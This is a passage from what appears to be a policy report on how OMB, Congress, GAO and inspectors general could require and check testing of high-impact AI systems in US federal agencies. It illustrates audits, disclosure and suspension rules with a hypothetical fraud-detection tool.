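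Under M-25-21, agencies must be ready to report on the minimum practices in the annual inventory, during "periodic accountability reviews" and whenever OMB asks. It isn't clear whether OMB has held one of these reviews. OMB could begin with Veterans Affairs, Justice and Homeland Security, which together have 86% of the uses labeled high-impact, and ask each for its test reports. It could also ask agencies for the determinations behind the 110 uses that they presumed were high-impact and then decided were not.

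OMB sets the inventory questions in separate instructions, so it can change them without rewriting the memorandum. It could ask agencies for the date of the test, the number of cases and the error rates, instead of asking whether they have tested a system. Vought also told the Chief AI Officer Council, which OMB chairs, to develop shared templates, and a standard test report would be a useful one.

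Under the Clinger-Cohen Act of 1996, OMB's director can also hold agency heads accountable for their spending on information technology, for example by recommending a smaller budget or restricting money that Congress has already provided. OMB could therefore withhold funds for an agency's fraud detection tool until the agency produced a test report.

OMB may not want to do any of this. In the same memorandum, Vought told agencies to "cut down on bureaucratic bottlenecks" and to keep AI requirements to the minimum necessary. OMB may also struggle to compare agencies that each follow their own procedures, as Langevin warns. She cites a 2023 study in which researchers could verify fewer than 40% of the actions required under key federal AI rules.

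OMB can't bind its next director or give the public a right to sue. Those changes need an act of Congress.

### What Congress could add

Congress could write the minimum practices into statute, so that OMB could no longer replace them at will, as it did in 2025. But if Congress copied M-25-21, it would also make phrases such as "where feasible" permanent. Congress would do better to enact a few firm duties, such as testing before launch against limits set in advance, and leave the methods to NIST.

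Congress could also use an appropriations act to bar an agency from spending money on running a high-impact system until the agency has sent the test results to its oversight committees. There is a precedent in 10 U.S.C. 4171, which bars a major weapons program from moving to full production before it completes operational testing. The funding condition should cover every AI use that OMB presumes to be high-impact, because an agency could otherwise keep its money by removing the high-impact label.

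A third option is outside evaluation. Congress could create a civilian equivalent of the Pentagon's testing office or give the job to NIST. Given the cuts to the Pentagon's office, a new office would need some protection for its budget.

Finally, Congress can forbid a particular use. The law firm Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists a bill to stop the health department from testing WISeR, a Medicare program. WISeR would try out AI and other technology to speed up decisions on whether Medicare will cover certain treatments. Langevin fears that a wrong flag could delay or deny care that a patient needs.

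### The bills of 2025 and 2026

Several bills address agencies' own use of AI or the standards agencies would need to test it. The table gives their status as of August 3, 2026, mostly from Steptoe's tracker, which covers selected bills.

| Bill | Main sponsors | What it would do about testing or oversight | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Leadership in AI Act (H.R. 8516) | Lieu, Obernolte | NIST writes minimum requirements for agencies' AI and standards for testing purchases | Introduced |
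| Federal AI Risk Management Act (H.R. 8819) | Lieu, Nunn, Beyer | NIST writes standards for agencies and contractors, based on its risk framework | Introduced |
| Eliminating Bias in Algorithmic Systems Act (H.R. 7110, S. 3680) | Lee, Markey | Agencies' civil rights offices report to Congress on biased algorithms | Introduced |
| SBA AI Utilization Act (H.R. 8881) | Finstad, Latimer | The Small Business Administration reports yearly on its AI, including benefits and risks | Passed House June 23, 2026 |
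| TEST AI Act (S. 1633) | Luján | NIST runs a pilot program to develop ways of measuring AI systems | Introduced |
| VET AI Act (S. 2615) | Hickenlooper | NIST writes voluntary guidelines for internal and external checks | Introduced |
| AI Guardrails Act (S. 4113) | Slotkin | Limits the Defense Department's use of AI | Introduced |
| Defense authorization for 2027 (H.R. 8800, S. 4784) | Rogers, Wicker | The Senate committee's draft writes the senior review of autonomous weapons into law | House version passed July 22, 2026 |
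| Great American AI Act | Obernolte, Trahan | GAO evaluates agencies' progress in adopting AI | Discussion draft, June 2026 |

None of these bills had become law by August 3, and it isn't clear whether any has advanced since. Any that haven't become law when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will expire. The defense bill has the best prospects, since Congress passes one every year.

The *American Leadership in AI Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) would do the most for testing in civilian agencies. Its sponsors based it on the work of a House task force, which had 24 members from 20 committees, according to the business news site PYMNTS. NIST would have to write its requirements so that someone can check whether a system meets them. It would send those that are ready to the secretary of commerce, who can make such standards binding on agencies. M-25-21 has no comparable technical standard.

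The bill also addresses weaknesses in the Chief AI Officer role. Langevin found that some of these officers are acting officials or combine the job with unrelated duties. The bill would require the officer to be a full-time employee where practicable, and an agency that appointed anyone else would have to explain why to GAO. The officer would also have to review systems already in use for potential harm.

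The testing standards could take years, however, because NIST must first study existing voluntary standards, and the bill sets no deadline for that study and makes it depend on funding. The requirements would not apply to national security systems. The *Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026), a separate bill that the House sent to its science committee in May, contains much the same plan for NIST standards.

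The Great American AI Act is less promising for this purpose. Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) describes a broad draft whose best-known provision would override state AI laws. FedScoop reported that the draft would also give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation a legal basis and authorize $100 million a year for it, but the center's guidelines would be voluntary. A GAO report on how quickly agencies adopt AI might include little about whether the AI works.

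OMB could borrow a definition of "adverse outcome" from the *PREPARED for AI Act* (U.S. Congress), which Senators Peters and Tillis introduced in 2024. The bill defined the term as a malfunction that leads to certain serious harms, such as damage to someone's health. With a shared definition, agencies could report failures in a form that others could compare. The bill expired at the end of the last Congress, and it isn't clear whether anyone has reintroduced it.

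### What an auditor would ask for

GAO's 2021 accountability framework contains 31 practices under four headings: governance, data, performance and monitoring. GAO gives questions to ask for each practice, and for most it also lists documents to collect and people to interview. Inspectors general and agency lawyers can use the framework for their own reviews without waiting for a request from Congress. An audit of the hypothetical fraud tool might go as follows.

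**Governance.** The auditor would ask what the agency wants the tool to achieve, how much risk it will tolerate and who has the authority to correct problems. The written goals should be specific enough to measure. The auditor would also interview managers, lawyers and examiners to find out whether they understand the goals the same way, and check whether the tool works better than the old process. GAO advises agencies to include access to data and models in their contracts, because an auditor may otherwise have little to inspect.

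About the data, the auditor would ask where the training claims came from and how the agency kept them separate from the test claims. GAO tells auditors to run their own statistical analysis on a sample of the training data rather than rely on the agency's assurance that the data are reliable. Auditors should also check whether the test claims resemble the ones the office receives. If the vendor trained the tool on claims from one state, it may do badly on claims from other states.

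**Performance.** The agency would have to produce its test plan, its results and its reasons for choosing its performance measures. The auditor would then run test cases through the model to check whether the results can be reproduced, and compare error rates between groups of people. GAO also wants auditors to look at how work is divided between staff and software. If each examiner has to clear 40 flagged claims in an eight-hour day, each claim gets 12 minutes, and the human review is probably weaker than the agency's documents suggest.

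For monitoring, GAO recommends deciding in advance how much "drift" is acceptable. Data drift means the cases have changed, for example because more seasonal workers are applying. Model drift means the same kind of claim no longer carries the same risk of fraud. The auditor would ask for the monitoring schedule, the results and a record of corrections. How often to check depends on the job. GAO notes that phishing-detection software, for example, needs frequent checks because the senders keep changing their methods.

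Another monitoring practice is to identify the conditions under which an agency may expand a system. An auditor could ask the FAA for the conditions it set for expanding SMART.

GAO lets each agency set its own limits, so a well-documented tool could satisfy many of these practices and still make too many mistakes. The framework also predates the chatbots that many federal workers now use, so auditors would need to add tests for invented facts and for answers that change when someone rewords the question.

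### Why auditors can't stop a system

GAO can recommend changes but can't require agencies to make them. An agency has to tell Congress within 180 days what it has done about a recommendation, but it can report that it has done nothing. In *Veterans Affairs*, GAO's testimony to a House subcommittee, Harris (2025) said that the Department of Veterans Affairs still hadn't carried out a December 2023 recommendation to correct its AI inventory. GAO can also draw attention to a program by adding it to the High-Risk List. Veterans' health care has been on that list since 2015, so the listing alone doesn't force quick change.

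Congress probably couldn't give GAO the power to suspend an AI system. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court held that the Comptroller General, who heads GAO, can't exercise executive power because Congress can remove him or her from office. Congress could more plausibly give the power to inspectors general, who belong to the executive branch. But an inspector general who had ordered a system back into service would later be a poor judge of whether it should have been running.

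Both can publish a finding that an agency has no adequate test. The agency's head, OMB or Congress would then have to decide whether to act, and would find it harder to claim ignorance.

### A minimum answer

Every oversight body could expect an agency to answer the same nine questions about any high-impact system. The table gives example answers for the fraud tool, using invented details, and shows whether existing rules already require the agency to have the information.

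| Item | Example | Must the agency already have it? |
|---|---|---|
| System and version | Claims screener, version 4.1; a flag suspends payment | Mostly; M-25-21 requires system documentation but doesn't mention versions |
| Test date and launch date | Tested in March, launched in June | Partly; the inventory asks for the launch date but not the test date |
| Test data and conditions | 11,000 old claims, including 1,000 known frauds; no incomplete forms | Yes for the data, which the impact assessment must summarize; less clearly for the conditions |
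| Error rates by relevant group | Missed 10% of frauds; wrongly flagged 14% of honest claims from one ethnic group and 4% of others | No |
| Pass mark set in advance | Miss no more than 15% of frauds; wrongly flag no more than 5% of honest claims in any group | No |
| Reviewer | A statistician from another bureau, who advised against automatic suspensions | Yes, including the reviewer's comments |
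| Legal basis | The statute that allows suspensions, and the date a lawyer checked it | Partly; Privacy Act notices cite the authority for keeping records |
| Known limits | Not tested on claims from seasonal workers | Partly; M-25-21 encourages agencies to document the limits of AI they buy |
| Monitoring results | 12% of flags were right in October, down from 15% in September | Yes, where monitoring is feasible |

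A reader of this answer would see that the tool had failed its own test for one ethnic group and that the agency launched it anyway. The reader would see the failure by comparing the error rates by group with the pass mark, the only two items in the answer that no general rule requires. OMB could require both by amending M-25-21.

For most of the other items, the agency would mainly have to copy information from its files. If it can't, it may not have carried out the minimum practices. The answer has to include the law the agency relies on, but not a lawyer's confidential advice. Agencies could limit answers about classified systems to readers with security clearances.

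### Should agencies publish their results?

GAO's framework supports giving outsiders information about a system's design, operation and limitations. Langevin argues that people are less likely to accept AI in sensitive areas if they doubt it is governed responsibly. She cites an October 2025 Pew survey in which 44% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI effectively and 47% did not.

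Publishing details such as the features that raise a fraud score is a serious security concern, but criminals would learn much less from knowing that the tool misses 10% of frauds. GAO says that disclosure should take account of privacy, law enforcement and national security, so an agency could publish overall figures and give the details to auditors.

Agencies should refuse contract terms that would stop them from publishing an error rate measured on their own claims, because that rate doesn't reveal a vendor's code. Vendors may still object that publishing it would reveal trade secrets. GAO acknowledges that some companies conceal how their software works to protect such secrets, and participants in the forum behind its framework wanted to protect developers' intellectual property.

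Published error rates can also mislead. An agency with a better tool may report a higher error rate than another agency because it tested on harder cases. That is a good reason to publish the test conditions with the error rates.

### Who would do independent testing?

In the foreword to its AI accountability framework, GAO asks how anyone can know that AI is doing its job without independent ways to verify it. Representative Beyer wanted such verification for SMART, but OMB memo M-25-21 requires only an internal review of the impact assessment.

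The shortage of experts is the hardest objection to answer. Ariga (2023), then GAO's chief data scientist, told a Senate committee that the government lacked the skills it needed to buy or use AI. Harris reported that Veterans Affairs and other agencies struggled to attract specialists because they had to compete with private companies. Langevin notes that the shortage is worst at small agencies, though some of their tools affect people with little money or power.

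Auditors don't need an AI specialist for every question. According to INTOSAI Journal's *GAO Publishes Groundbreaking Framework for AI Accountability*, GAO's framework helps non-experts ask the right questions. Anyone can check, for example, whether an agency tested a system before launching it. Designing a good test takes expertise, so one team shared by many agencies makes more sense than a separate team in each.

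Cost is also a fair concern, since agencies told GAO that they lacked money for AI projects. If experts spent half an hour checking each of the 11,000 claims in the fraud tool's test, they would need 5,500 hours, less than a fifth of the 29,250 hours that examiners would spend each year on the tool's flags. If an independent test took two people one month, testing all 445 high-impact uses across the government would take about 74 years of staff time, while testing a random sample of 60 would take ten years.

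A private laboratory that depends on an agency for its next contract may be reluctant to fail a tool the agency favors. Testers would be more independent if they reported to OMB or an inspector general rather than to the office that wants to use the system.

### Should someone approve systems before launch?

Some lawmakers want the government to approve AI products before companies release them. Steptoe's tracker includes a bill from Senator Sanders and Representative Ocasio-Cortez that would halt construction of AI data centers until Congress passes laws that, among other things, ensure such approval. This is much broader than approving the systems agencies use, but the same reasoning could apply to those systems.

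Vought takes the opposite view and wants officials at the lowest appropriate level to accept risk so that agencies can act quickly. Experience with security reviews partly supports him. Officials at Veterans Affairs told GAO that waiting for FedRAMP authorizations had delayed their purchases of generative AI. A central office that approved ten systems a month would need almost four years to approve the 445 high-impact uses already on the list, and some tools would be out of date before they were reviewed.

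Delay can also hurt people. If a hospital tool would catch infections earlier, then every month it waits for approval, some patients' infections are caught later than they could have been. It is therefore hard to justify requiring every high-impact AI system to get advance approval from outside the agency. That requirement makes more sense for a small group of systems whose mistakes nobody can undo, such as software that controls a nuclear reactor. The agency could launch other high-impact systems on its own authority once it had filed the nine-item answer.

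### When should suspension be automatic?

M-25-21 requires agencies to stop high-impact uses of AI that don't comply, but each agency decides whether its own uses comply. OMB or Congress could add a deadline for producing test reports. For example, an agency that couldn't produce one within 30 days of a request from OMB or an auditor would have to return to its previous process until it could.

The main objection is that switching off a useful system may do more harm than leaving it on. The agency could sometimes avoid this by suspending only the harmful consequence. In the fraud example, it could keep the flags but continue paying flagged claims until an examiner has reviewed them. Over three months, that would spare about 12,400 honest claimants a wrongful suspension. Examiners could still investigate the 2,250 frauds the tool flagged, though the agency might have to recover some of the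 money. For a hospital alarm with no safe substitute, the Chief AI Officer could grant a waiver.

A deadline based on missing records is also safer than one based on an official's opinion of how well a system works. The agency either has a test report or it doesn't, so an opponent of the program can't trigger a suspension just by sending more letters.

### Will agencies just tick the boxes?

Any of these proposals could add paperwork without improving the tests. Vought wants agencies' AI policies to be understandable and practical, which a 40-page form would not be. Agencies under pressure might also set a pass mark so low that every tool would meet it, or write the test report after the launch and backdate it.

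Oversight bodies could make it harder for agencies to claim they had tested a system properly when they hadn't by asking for numbers instead of a "yes," because an auditor can check numbers. If an agency says its tool wrongly flags 5% of honest claims, an inspector general could run 2,000 new honest claims through it and expect about 100 wrong flags. If the tool flagged 180, the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance, and the agency would have to explain whether the claims had changed or the original test was wrong. If agencies didn't know which systems auditors would pick, they would have a reason to test all of them properly.
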